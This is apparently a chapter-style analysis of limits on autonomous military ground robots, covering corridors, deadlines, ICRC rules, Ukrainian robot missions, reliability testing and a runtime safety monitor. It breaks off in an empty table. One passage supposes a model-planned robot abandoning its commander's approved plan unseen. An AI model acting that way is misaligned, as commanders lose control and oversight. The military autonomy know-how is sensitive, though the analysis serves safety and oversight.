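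On the supply run, the commander might allow the robot a corridor 10 km long and 500 m wide. Its area is 5 km², less than 2% of the circle the robot could otherwise reach in an hour, and it does not grow however long the robot is out of contact. An officer can study that much ground on recent photographs and ask neighbouring units about it. This is a large gain for a simple rule, provided software can keep the robot inside the corridor, which needs separate testing.

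When a drone attacks a robot, the best shelter may be a culvert 30 m outside the robot's assigned corridor. If the robot may cross the boundary in an emergency, the enemy can chase it out of the corridor, but an absolute boundary would keep it in the open, even if the line was drawn only for convenience. The commander therefore needs to mark which boundaries the robot may cross. It should never cross a line around a schoolyard, but it might reasonably be allowed to cross the edge of a field.

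De Boisboissel also says that leaders must be able to take back control at any time, but jamming can make that impossible while the robot is acting alone. As a fallback, he wants designers to let the machine neutralise itself if its software recognises an unexpected and potentially dangerous situation. However, software is least dependable at recognising what its designers did not expect, and a robot that shuts down beside a road patrolled by drones could put a passenger in greater danger.

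The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) arrives at similar limits through the law of war, but only for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) begins its argument with the point that the user of such a weapon does not know which object will trigger a strike, where, or when. People must judge whether an attack is lawful, and with these weapons they must do so before activation. They must therefore judge every strike that could happen throughout the area and period.

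People can judge a series of attacks in advance only if few situations could arise. The ICRC therefore calls for limits on how long autonomous weapons operate, over what area, and for how many engagements. It would also restrict them to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and to situations without civilians. If soldiers have requisitioned a civilian truck, it is a lawful target only while it serves them, and a weapon that searches for trucks of that shape may find one full of fleeing civilians. A tank is much less likely to change its status during the mission.

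States have put time limits on weapons before. A 1907 convention allowed unanchored contact mines at sea only if they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. In 1996, states agreed on a landmine protocol that included time limits, fencing and monitoring. Most states then decided that these measures were not enough for mines that a person sets off, and banned those mines in 1997.

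This history supports time limits but also shows that they may not be enough. The ICRC draws the same distinction for autonomous weapons and wants a complete ban on those that target people, a position it restated in March (ICRC, 2026). On that view, no time limit would make it acceptable for software on an armed supply robot to choose a person as its target.

Diplomats have taken up some of these ideas. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS included a defined perimeter and limits on duration, area and number of engagements. Some of this may have changed in the group's final report. In a transcript from the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria complains that the final text lacked important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia wanted each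 state to decide the specific forms of human control.

Neither the ICRC's paper nor the December draft gives a number of hours or square kilometres, which is probably wise. The ICRC expects the risk of relevant changes to grow with the size of the area, the length of the operation and the speed at which the situation develops. Ten minutes may be too long next to a market, while several hours may be acceptable at sea, far from any shipping.

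These legal limits do not cover the unarmed supply robot, although it can draw a drone strike onto a farmhouse. De Boisboissel's rule covers that danger because he applies it to any autonomy, not just to weapons.

### Writing out the whole mission

A corridor and a deadline do not specify what the robot should do within them. A group at the Naval Postgraduate School in California developed a way to specify this, mainly for uncrewed submarines. They draw the mission as a chart of goals. The vehicle can achieve a goal, fail at it, or be about to break a limit, such as a minimum distance from shipping lanes, and the chart gives the next goal for each outcome.

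In the group's standard example, a submarine searches an area, takes a sample there, searches another area, meets a second vehicle and returns home. Before the launch, a person plays the submarine. The computer presents a goal, the person types in the outcome, and the computer moves to the goal that the chart gives for that outcome. In an early version, where goals could only succeed or fail, the mission could unfold in just 18 ways, so one person could try them all.

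A chart for the supply run might look like this:

| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails | If a limit is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive to the position | Goal 2 | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 2. Unload supplies and take the wounded soldier aboard | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 3. Drive the soldier to the surgeon | End | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 4. Drive home empty | End | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Stop in a sheltered place and call for help | End | End | End |

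This mission can unfold in 35 ways. In one of them, the time limit comes close while soldiers are still lifting the wounded man aboard, and the robot breaks off and drives home without him. Each line of the chart looked reasonable, but the problem appeared only when someone followed the lines in sequence. A commander who finds this problem before departure can change it.

The chart must not contain loops, so that every mission eventually ends. Loops are allowed inside a single goal, but the goal fails if it exceeds a time limit. This limit would free the robot that kept hiding from a drone every 12 minutes. The robot alternates between hiding and driving inside goal 3, so when time runs out, it moves on to goal 5 and calls for help. Whether that is better than driving on is debatable, but the rule is written in a table that a medic can read and dispute.

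The group also wants software to check whether the vehicle suits the mission. The vehicle must be able to pursue every goal and to detect when it is about to break any of the limits. If an officer orders a robot to keep 200 m away from civilians but the robot cannot detect civilians, the software would reject the mission. This guards against officers relying on limits that the robot cannot follow.

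The group tested earlier forms of the method on two small submarines in Monterey Bay, including missions that branched when a goal failed. They added the separate ending for limits later and tested it only in simulation. A submarine in open water also encounters fewer people and obstacles than a ground robot in a shelled village, so these tests give little evidence of how well the method would work there.

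The charts have to stay short because ten goals in a row with three endings each can unfold in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways, too many for anyone to play through by hand. Even a complete rehearsal proves only that every ending has an instruction, not that the robot will report the right ending. If the robot stops at the wrong house and mistakes it for the position, it reports success and goes on to the next goal. "Failure" is also broad. The chart sends the robot to the same goal whether a fallen tree, a flood or a column of refugees blocks the road.

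The group would keep artificial intelligence out of the top level of the mission because nobody could test how it would reason in every situation. They accept it within a single goal, where the chart already provides for failure. Scout AI's Fury instead lets a large model plan and replan the mission. Replanning helps when something happens that a chart doesn't cover. However, if the link is down, the robot may abandon the plan the commander approved without the commander knowing. For a supply run along a known route, the chart seems the better choice, because a person can check it and the robot can handle most of the likely surprises by stopping or turning back. Replanning is easier to justify when the task itself is uncertain, such as finding a missing soldier.

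### Directives for moments without a supervisor

Someone still has to make the judgements that go into the chart. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that a commander record them in an "advance control directive", a document that authorises what a system may do during a period when people cannot intervene. It is meant for events too fast for live control, such as an attack by an FPV drone, and for long, uneventful tasks, such as hours of driving, when a supervisor's attention drifts.

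The commander would first rehearse the mission in a simulator with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. The simulator slows down fast events and speeds up slow ones so people can consider each decision at a human pace. A three-second drone attack might take ten minutes in rehearsal, and a three-hour drive might take twenty.

Devitt suggests that the directive describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather in which the approval applies, and the permitted missions. It should also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, how to recover a damaged machine, and what data the machine must keep for later review. For the supply robot, the directive might limit hiding to a total of 40 minutes while a wounded soldier is aboard.

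Devitt gives the example of an autonomous vessel that comes near a stranded ship with Australian citizens aboard. The vessel could help, but would reveal its location. The supply robot could face a similar choice if its passenger's condition worsens, because a radio call for a medic may give away its hiding place. If nobody has decided beforehand what the robot should do, it will probably follow whatever default a programmer chose. A directive lets someone with the authority to decide and the time to think make the choice in advance.

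The idea comes from medicine, where patients have used advance care directives since the 1970s to tell doctors which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. Devitt acknowledges that such directives have been of some use, for instance to people with dementia, but that much research has found no link to the outcomes that matter. Illnesses change quickly, and few conversations beforehand are detailed enough to cover those changes.

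Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind, and that people can restrict it to functions for which planning works. This answers only part of the problem, because restricting the robot makes it more predictable but leaves the road, the enemy and the passenger's wound as unpredictable as before. The medical evidence is mostly about unpredictable circumstances of this kind.

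Soldiers have had similar trouble with detailed plans. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. The alternative is to tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how. A robot under a directive has less freedom than those subordinates, because it compares what it senses with the scenarios in the document and carries out the action someone chose for the closest one. If even the closest scenario is a poor match, following the directive could be worse than stopping.

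Armed robots also raise a legal difficulty. The ICRC holds that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own. The duty to do everything feasible to cancel the attack still applies if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A commander can specify in advance when the robot should hold its fire, but without a communications link cannot act on what a scout reports ten minutes later. The ICRC would tolerate a weapon that its user cannot switch off remotely only if the weapon can reliably neutralise itself.

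The medical comparison is most useful for deciding what the person signing must know. A patient's consent means little if the doctors withheld important facts, and Devitt applies the same standard to commanders. An officer who is told that the robot finds cover "83% of the time", but not that its chance of succeeding three times in a row may be close to even, has not properly agreed to the mission. The document should include both figures, since whoever signs it is also supposed to answer for it. Devitt notes that Australia, the chapter's case study, has not committed to using such directives.

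### When the time runs out far from home

Anyone who sets a deadline must also specify what the machine should do when it passes. A sea mine can shut down, because it is then no longer a danger. But if a supply robot shuts down 8 km from home, it leaves a wounded soldier in a field. If it keeps driving, it crosses ground that the commander had checked only for an earlier time.

The simplest precaution is to turn back in time. The robot should start for home when

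time left = distance home / speed + reserve

A robot with a three-hour limit, a speed of 10 km/h and a 20-minute reserve must turn back from a point 8 km from home no later than 112 minutes after departure. This assumes the way home stays open. If shelling destroys the bridge behind the robot, or drones force it to hide for longer than the reserve, it will still be on the road when the three hours end.

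A deadline would not limit the robot if the robot could extend it. For autonomous weapons, the December draft by the GGE on LAWS called on states to ensure that a system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. The commander therefore has to decide any extension beforehand, for example by allowing another hour only for the drive to the surgeon.

It helps to set separate deadlines for driving and for shooting. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons that users cannot deactivate to have a self-neutralising mechanism and a backup that stops them from functioning as autonomous weapons once they no longer serve their purpose. On an armed supply robot, that could mean locking the gun while the robot keeps driving. The robot may then be unable to defend the soldier it is carrying, but it cannot shoot a family that returned to the village after the order was given.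 It keeps driving because the soldier may well die if it stops.

People along the route can also shorten the time that a single order has to cover. When the robot reaches the position, the soldiers there can check the wounded man, pass on what they know about the road and, if the commander has given them the authority, set a new deadline for the return. The robot then leaves with an order that is minutes old rather than one given before it set out. The longest stretch without a human decision falls from three hours to perhaps one, and if the robot is not confined to a corridor, the area it could be in falls to a ninth.

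## What ground robots in Ukraine do without an operator

A supply robot may drive for an hour without a human decision, even if it received new orders just before leaving its position. Ukraine's ground robots now make about a thousand supply and evacuation trips a day, but the published evidence suggests that people steer the robots on almost all of them.

### A thousand trips a day

The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence counts these trips in DELTA, a software system in which units plan and report their missions. Specialists at Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, check the reports, and units earn "e-points" that they can spend on equipment. In two weeks of December 2025, 82 units joined the scheme, and the specialists verified 4,300 supply missions and about 60 evacuations by these units, according to ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026).

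Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) gives the ministry's figures for supply and evacuation missions since then:

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,511 | 7,960 | 9,072 | 11,028 | 14,059 | 16,663 | 19,935 | 25,136 | 28,491 | 31,398 |

These add up to about 171,000 missions in ten months. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) attributes the missions to the Defence Forces as a whole, so the totals are national. Some reports credit them to the National Guard, which is only one part of Ukraine's forces. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) does so for January and August, but this looks like a translation error, because the Ukrainian version has НРК, the abbreviation for ground robots,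 where the English has the National Guard (НГУ).

Most of the trips are simple supply runs, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Ground robots also attack, scout, lay and clear mines, and launch drones, but the monthly totals leave those jobs out. The share of work done by robots varies greatly by job. Around Pokrovsk, they were delivering up to 90% of supplies to front-line positions in November 2025, according to BBC reporting cited in Kirichenko's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026). UA.News puts their share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3%.

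Part of the growth may come from wider reporting. The number of units reporting missions rose from 117 to 230 in about five months, according to Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*. If those figures correspond to January and May, units averaged 64 missions each in January and 61 in May. Some of the additional units had probably just received robots, while others may have had them for months before they started reporting.

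UA.News' *У вересні Mission Control зафіксувала понад 1,8 млн результатів виконаних місій* (2026) reports a second count from DELTA, of almost 168,000 supply missions by ground robots from March through September. The monthly figures for the same period add up to only about 124,000, even with evacuations included. The higher count covers reports that operators filed and the lower one covers verified missions, which may explain the gap.

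Neither count separates trips steered by a person from trips steered by software, so a thousand trips a day is evidence that robots are useful, but not that they are autonomous.

### Who steered and who fired

Accounts of individual operations contain more about who did what.

| Case | Task | What people did | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptsi, December 2024 | Attack a Russian position | Planned the routes, steered every machine, then occupied the position | No swarm control, and no reported choice of targets |
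| Machine-gun robot, summer 2025 | Hold a position for 45 days | Steered the robot, controlled its gun and serviced it every two days | No reported decisions, though the maker offers autonomous movement |
| Capture announced in April 2026 | Take a position without infantry | Probably steered the machines and controlled their weapons | Not disclosed |
| Operation Vivaldi, autumn 2026 | Support an offensive | Planned the offensive and fought alongside the robots | Not disclosed in any detail |
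| Lava regiment, October 2026 | Deliver supplies over 20 km | Chose the route, supervised, and drove 1.4 km | Steered for about 18.6 km |

The Khartiia Brigade of the National Guard carried out the Lyptsi attack, north of Kharkiv. At first the only source was the brigade itself, and its spokesperson did not give the date or say which positions it had destroyed, as the Institute for the Study of War noted in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024). Officers later gave reporters more details. According to The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), just under 100 soldiers took part and launched around 30 drones, or about three people per drone, and each drone had its own pilot.

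The planners had to do much of the thinking that infantry would have done on the spot. A staff officer with the call sign Shuhai explains in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault* that a crater or trench can stop a ground robot, so his team mapped exact routes in advance. A single rainstorm could change the ground, and the team had to update the maps almost daily. One robot still got stuck, and a gun turret bogged down on the way back. The assault used only robots, but the capture also involved infantry, who moved in right after the robots had finished.

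The machine-gun robot was a tracked Droid TW 12.7 belonging to NC13, a company of the Third Army Corps. Tucker's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* reports that it defended an intersection for 45 days while its operator sat some 10 km away. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) adds that aerial drones detected enemy movement and passed targeting data to the operator. The robot therefore took the place of soldiers at the intersection, but a person still decided whether to shoot.

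It also needed more human help than "held a position alone" suggests. TSN's *Український робот півтора місяця самостійно стримував наступ росіян* reports that the robot moved between positions at the request of a command post. Every two days a crew spent four hours getting it ready again, or two hours once they began swapping the batteries. At four hours every two days, the robot was out of action about 8% of the time, and somebody else had to watch the intersection then.

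It is unclear how much danger the crew faced. TSN describes them travelling to the position to do this work, whereas LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks* describes the robot going to a team more than two miles behind the front for maintenance. If the crew went forward, they still entered the danger zone every two days, though this was much safer than having soldiers there constantly.

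Less is known about the capture of a position that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced in April 2026. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports his claim that this was the first time in the war that a position had been captured without infantry, and that Russian soldiers surrendered. However, Glavcom's *Універсальний солдат* had reported a very similar operation in 2025, in which the Third Assault Brigade cleared positions in the Kharkiv region with only drones and ground robots, several Russians surrendered to the robots, and Ukrainian forces then occupied the trenches.

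The Independent's *Ukraine’s land robots are revolutionising the shapeshifting war with Russia* (2026) credits the April claim to the same brigade. Zelenskyy may have been referring to the earlier attack, or to a new one that he considered the first because no infantry followed. Either way, "without infantry" means that Ukraine had no infantry at the position, and does not imply that the weapons operated without human control. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that people still operate most ground robots remotely, and that autonomy mainly covers specific tasks such as highlighting enemy positions that have already been identified.

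Operation Vivaldi was much larger. In this offensive around Lyman, which Ukraine made public in September 2026, heavy drones carried ground robots to the flanks and rear of Russian positions. According to the retired Australian general Mick Ryan (2026), other robots breached obstacles, carried supplies, laid mines and evacuated the wounded. He stresses that they supported infantry and did not replace the usual combination of forces. Tucha (2026) reports in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* that NC13 also took part. Vivaldi is good evidence that an army can use ground robots for many jobs in one offensive, but it tells us little about autonomy, because people could have steered every robot in all of these jobs.

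### The Lava regiment's supply run

In late October 2026, Khartiia, by then a corps, announced that software had driven a robot from its Lava regiment for 93% of a 20 km supply run in the Kharkiv sector. The operator drove the other 1.4 km, according to the corps' statement, which Interfax-Ukraine carried in *"Лава" вперше в історії провела успішну місію НРК*. When Radio Svoboda journalists watched a Khartiia supply run in 2025, soldiers steered the robot remotely from the launch point to the forward positions.

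Before the mission, another robot travelled the route and scanned it with lidar, which measures distances using laser pulses, to produce a three-dimensional model of the terrain. The supply robot then used this model to follow the route while its cameras detected the road, its edges and any obstacles, and the software decided how to proceed. The operator could correct the path and set the speed for each stretch. The company Apex AI is developing the software, and the regiment helped set the requirements and test it.

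People had set the destination and route before the robot left, so the software did not have to choose between the road and the tree line. The scan showed the shape of the ground, including dips that a low camera would pick up late, and the first robot's trip suggested that the route was passable. The software still had to work out where on the track to drive, whether an object was in the way, and how to get past it.

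In the supply run, all of these decisions concerned movement. Nothing in the corps' account suggests that the software had to decide whether to hide from a drone or abandon the delivery. In fact, UA.News reports that the soldiers see part of the benefit as freeing operators to watch for mines and FPV drone ambushes. By Perrot's distinction, the run demonstrated operational autonomy but not decisional autonomy.

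The US Army's small Husky had similar help, because a person drove every test route before the robot did. But most of the Husky's routes were 250 m or shorter and nobody was attacking it, so driving 18.6 km in a combat zone is a considerable advance.

A robot has to survive the route once to scan it before another can drive it autonomously. Scanning adds a tenth to the number of trips if one scan serves ten deliveries, but doubles the number if rain or shelling makes a new scan necessary before each delivery. Using the same scan for weeks saves trips, but it keeps robots on a route where the enemy can learn to wait for them.

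The corps did not explain why the operator took over for the 1.4 km. The takeover may have been planned, for instance because that section was too complicated, or the software may have failed there. If the software failed and the link had also been down, the robot might have stopped there without delivering its cargo to the soldiers at the position.

The battalion's commander, Andrii Kopach, also expects robots with AI to depend less on a continuous link such as Starlink. This seems likely, since the robot doesn't need a new command every second, but the announcement doesn't describe a test with the link switched off.

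Kopach said in Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator* (2026) that "the operator stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher". He ultimately wants one dispatcher to manage several robots, but on this run one person was still supervising one robot.

The corps claimed that this was the first such mission in combat conditions. UA.News' *A Ukrainian ground drone carried out its first combat mission* attributes a broader claim to military officials, that it was a world first. The story circulated again in late November with the 1.4 km left out. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* says the robot covered nearly 20 km "without human intervention", which is true of the 18.6 km but not of the whole mission.

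Self-driving military vehicles were not new. Forecast International's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Rewriting the Rules of War* (2026) reports that two made by Overland AI had worked with American soldiers in the African Lion exercise earlier in 2026. That was an exercise, so it doesn't contradict the corps. The Lava run may well be the first publicly reported wartime supply mission of this length in which software did most of the driving. Public sources can't establish whether it was the first in the world, because an army could have kept an earlier one secret.

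### Replacing a third of the troops

Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, commander of the Third Army Corps, wants uncrewed systems to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026, according to Mint (2026), citing Reuters. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, set a goal of using them for all front-line logistics, News Anyway (2026) reports. Both goals are meant to get soldiers out of danger, which teleoperation alone can do.

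RAND notes that remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the number of personnel an army needs. This is a large part of autonomy's appeal in Ukraine. The army is short of people, so developers want one operator to run several drones or ground robots, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*.

By a rough calculation, autonomy could free about 470 trained operators. If each of October's 31,398 missions took an operator four hours, they took about 126,000 hours, or the full-time work of some 700 people at 180 hours a month. With one dispatcher for every three robots, about 230 people could do the same work. The saving would be welcome but small for an army that holds a front of more than 1,000 km, and loading, repairs and planning would still need people. Autonomy may help more by reducing crashes by tired drivers and the number of robots stranded when the link fails.

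The commander of a ground-robot company in the Kraken regiment, who uses the call sign Grek, told News Anyway that robots can take on the most dangerous parts of a mission while people provide judgement, control and responsibility. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that human oversight remains critical in decisions to engage.

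This may not last. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, denies that the goal is 100% autonomy, but UNIAN also quotes him as saying that autonomous systems are the future and that AI can automate part of the chain of engagement. An army that adopts software to save operators' time will be tempted to use it wherever operators are scarce, including for decisions about using force.

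Even the more modest aim of removing people from the front is only partly achievable. Kirichenko points out that soldiers still have to clear and hold the ground when small groups of Russians infiltrate a town. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, accepts that robots reduce casualties but thinks the technology is not good enough to replace people at scale.

### The missions that failed

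According to the Kyiv Independent, DELTA logs each successful mission and rewards the unit for it. The published totals don't include failed attempts, so October's 31,398 missions could have come from 33,000 attempts or from 60,000.

Soldiers' estimates of how long robots last give some idea of the losses. A platoon leader quoted by News Anyway says robots near the line of contact survive five to ten missions. A Khartiia commander with the call sign Mathematician, apparently Kopach, says they last 20 missions on some parts of the front but only three or four on his own.

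If a robot lasts *n* missions on average and each is equally dangerous, the chance of losing it on any one mission is

1 / *n*

Robots that last an average of 20 missions have a 5% chance of being lost on each one, and those that last an average of four have a 25% chance. A robot destroyed on the way home may already have delivered its supplies, so a unit could lose a quarter of its robots on every round of missions and still report a success rate much higher than 75%.

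A wounded passenger faces only the risk of the return trip. If the danger is equal in both directions, a 25% chance of loss over the mission means about a 13% chance on the way back. A platoon commander, call sign Miami, admitted to UNIAN that the wounded do not always agree to travel by robot. Khartiia names evacuation as the next step for its self-driving robots. A medic would need to know how often such a robot fails on the return trip before recommending it, and one successful supply run is not enough to estimate that.

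Videos of robots driving down a road or dodging drones also look much the same whether a person or software is steering, so viewers depend on the unit's caption to know which. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* shows that the first account of the machine-gun robot came from an interview with NC13's commander that the robot's manufacturer published. The commander's account may be accurate, but he wanted more such robots and the company wanted to sell them.

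## Testing learned behaviour and restraining it in use

A self-driving robot must be tested before a medic can trust it with a wounded soldier, and learned behaviour is harder to test than a written rule. If an engineer has written "stop if an obstacle is nearer than two metres", a tester can read the rule, then place boxes at 1.9 m and 2.1 m to check that the software follows it. A policy that learned to stop contains no such rule to read, and it may stop correctly for every box but still drive into a coil of wire because nothing in its training looked like wire.

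### Testing a black box

Testers often have to treat a learned policy as a black box. They choose what the robot encounters and observe what it does, but they cannot trace how the software produced that behaviour. Sometimes this is only because the maker has not shared the model. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems, tells testers to seek contract terms that give them the training data, trained models and training methods. Access helps most when a model is small enough for an engineer to read its weights, like the one in the Army's small robot.

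Training is also partly random, so the same data can produce different models on different runs. Testers can therefore approve only a specific trained model. If the maker repeats the training with the same data, the result is a new model that nobody has tested.

No one can list all the situations a robot may meet. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions could easily combine in billions to trillions of ways. Even a coarse list of four kinds of ground, three kinds of weather, day and night, and five enemy tactics gives 120 combinations, without counting differences in what the robot is carrying.

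CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a system may not reflect how well it performs in operation. For example, the covert robot that paused in the middle of a square would still have scored well on average distance from the soldier's path.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose that a robot fails with probability *p* on each run and that the runs are independent. The chance that it completes *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, testers usually look for the value of *p* at which such a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

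(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Each run is a supply trip of 10 km each way. After 300 runs without a failure, testers can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a robot that failed 1% of the time would get through all 300 without failing only 4.9% of the time. The table uses the full formula because the shortcut 3/*n* is inaccurate for very few runs.

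| Clean runs | Failure rate is below | Driving time at 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 10 | 26% | 20 hours |
| 30 | 10% | 60 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 600 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6,000 hours |

A single run, like the Lava regiment's, is therefore almost no evidence of reliability on its own. A chain of ten attempts requires a 99% success rate per attempt, and testers need about 300 attempts without a failure to support that rate.

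If the robot fails once, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so testers need about 470 runs rather than 300 to support "under 1%". They cannot restart the count, because a robot given enough fresh starts will eventually produce 300 clean runs by luck. A new count is fair if engineers repair the software, but the earlier runs then apply only to the old version.

### The same robot in November

The 1% limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose testers completed their 300 runs in July, on dry tracks, against drones that attacked from the air. By November the tracks are muddy, and the trees have lost the leaves that hid the robot. The enemy has also begun landing drones beside the road, where they wait for the robot. The July runs can't show that the robot's failure rate is still below 1% in these conditions.

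If only the mud is new, and 30% of trips cross it, the July results are still compatible with an overall failure rate of

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 100% ≈ 31%

Thirty clean runs in mud would bring this down to roughly 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%. Another 300 clean runs on dry tracks would barely change it. Testers therefore learn more from a few runs in each new condition than from a long record in a familiar one. Three hundred runs on the same track in one week may not be independent, since that week's weather affects them all.

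Supporting a claim that the failure rate is under 1% for each of the 120 combinations separately would take 36,000 runs without a failure. An army at war could in principle collect that much evidence in a little over a month at the rate of Ukraine's robot missions in October 2026, but only if it let software do the driving and recorded failures as carefully as successes.

Testers can complete runs much faster in a simulator than with a real robot, but 3,000 simulated runs without a failure put an upper bound only on the failure rate in the simulator. Testers can still use simulation to find the conditions in which a learned policy starts to fail, then test the real robot in those conditions.

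The formula treats failures as chance events, but an enemy can cause them deliberately. A robot that mishandles only one situation in 10,000 will probably pass the test, but an enemy who discovers that situation can create it every day. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) therefore calls for tests against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures.

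### Learning after the test

All these figures apply only while the software stays the same. The U.S. Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that if a system keeps learning in the field, test results give only a "snapshot" of it. In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. People may barely notice the change until the vehicle has to use a dirt road.

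New learning can also erase what a system learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Something similar happened to the simulated soldier that moved from Catalina to the campus. A robot can easily forget rare dangers in this way, because it may drive for weeks without meeting one. Strictly speaking, after 30 seconds of retraining, as on Wigness and colleagues' robot, 600 earlier hours of driving without a failure would no longer count as evidence of how the robot will behave.

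Researchers at the Army laboratory nevertheless had good reasons to want robots that learn after delivery. Craig Lennon, who described the rehearsed river crossing, said in a 2020 U.S. Army article that robots might learn new behaviours in operational environments "without coming home again to be checked". He also thought soldiers might have to teach a damaged robot a new way to move when its old one no longer worked. The article also cites a warning from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, that nobody had worked out how to keep certifying a system that learns throughout its life.

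In *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité*, Lambert warns against fast, unsupervised learning that adapts to an enemy's reactions. He argues that an algorithm that reconfigures itself in this way may act outside its users' purposes. Lambert works at the University of Namur, and the French army published his paper without adopting it as an official position. He accepts that an army faces a dilemma, since giving up self-learning weapons could leave it exposed to an enemy who has them.

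Lennon and Lambert disagree less than they seem to, because Lennon's robot learns from a soldier in a friendly area before the mission, whereas Lambert is worried about weapons that relearn by themselves during a battle. In a middle course, the robot learns under supervision, testers check the new version, and engineers then freeze all its weights for the mission. Recordings from the mission can still go into training the next version.

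A robot whose learned behaviour is frozen will keep repeating the same mistake. But operators can learn to work around a consistent mistake, which they have no chance to do with one that appears halfway through a mission.

Engineers can also reduce retesting by storing a new skill separately. If crossing a river is a separate behaviour that may start only at a river, the weights for driving on roads do not change and the earlier road tests remain valid. Testers then have to check the crossing and the switch into and out of it, because a robot that mistakes a flooded road for a river would use the new skill in the wrong place.

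American test rules already contain parts of this approach. The U.S. Department of Defense manual requires test plans to specify how often models are trained and which tests to repeat afterwards. Testers must also support ways to detect changes in the incoming data and to return a fielded system to an earlier version. For armed systems, the department's directive requires tests after any change to check that critical safety features still work. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon again if its algorithms, its surroundings or the expected countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved, unless the weapon is in an exempt category.

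Both documents have large gaps for ground robots. The manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The directive excludes unarmed vehicles. An unarmed supply robot that had learned by trial and error to hide would fall outside both, although the Pentagon's general test rules would still apply.

DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that he was concerned a rapid revision could compress testing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a committee text that would write the existing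 review into law and create a record of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational test office by two-thirds.

A memo of 28 September 2026 bears more directly on robots with net launchers. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it forbids the armed services to repeat a safety review of a counter-drone system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. That is reasonable for a launcher that stays the same. If a neural network controls when the launcher fires, retraining the network should count as a material change, even if the hardware stays the same.

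### One monitor, step by step

Since testing cannot cover everything, engineers also restrain the learned policy while it runs. The U.S. Department of Defense guidebook describes a "wrapper" around the policy that can intervene and bring the robot to a safe condition. The wrapper needs only the policy's proposed action, so it works even if engineers cannot see how the policy chose that action.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses a simple form of such a monitor:

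*a* = π(*s*) if the predicted next situation is in the safe set, otherwise *a* = π_b(*s*)

As before, π is the learned policy and *s* is what the robot senses. The backup controller, π_b, is a simpler program, such as one that only brakes. The safe set contains the situations from which the backup can keep the robot within its limits. A robot that starts in the safe set stays there, because the monitor allows only actions that end inside the set and the backup also keeps the robot inside.

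Suppose that the limit is a line around a schoolyard, which the supply robot must never cross. The backup brakes to a standstill. The robot is in the safe set if

distance to the line ≥ *v*² / (2*b*)

where *v* is its speed and *b* is how strongly it can brake. At 3 m/s, with braking of 1.5 m/s², it needs 3 m to stop. The monitor runs ten times a second.

| Time | Distance to the line | Policy proposes | Distance after that step | Monitor's response |
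|---|---|---|---|---|
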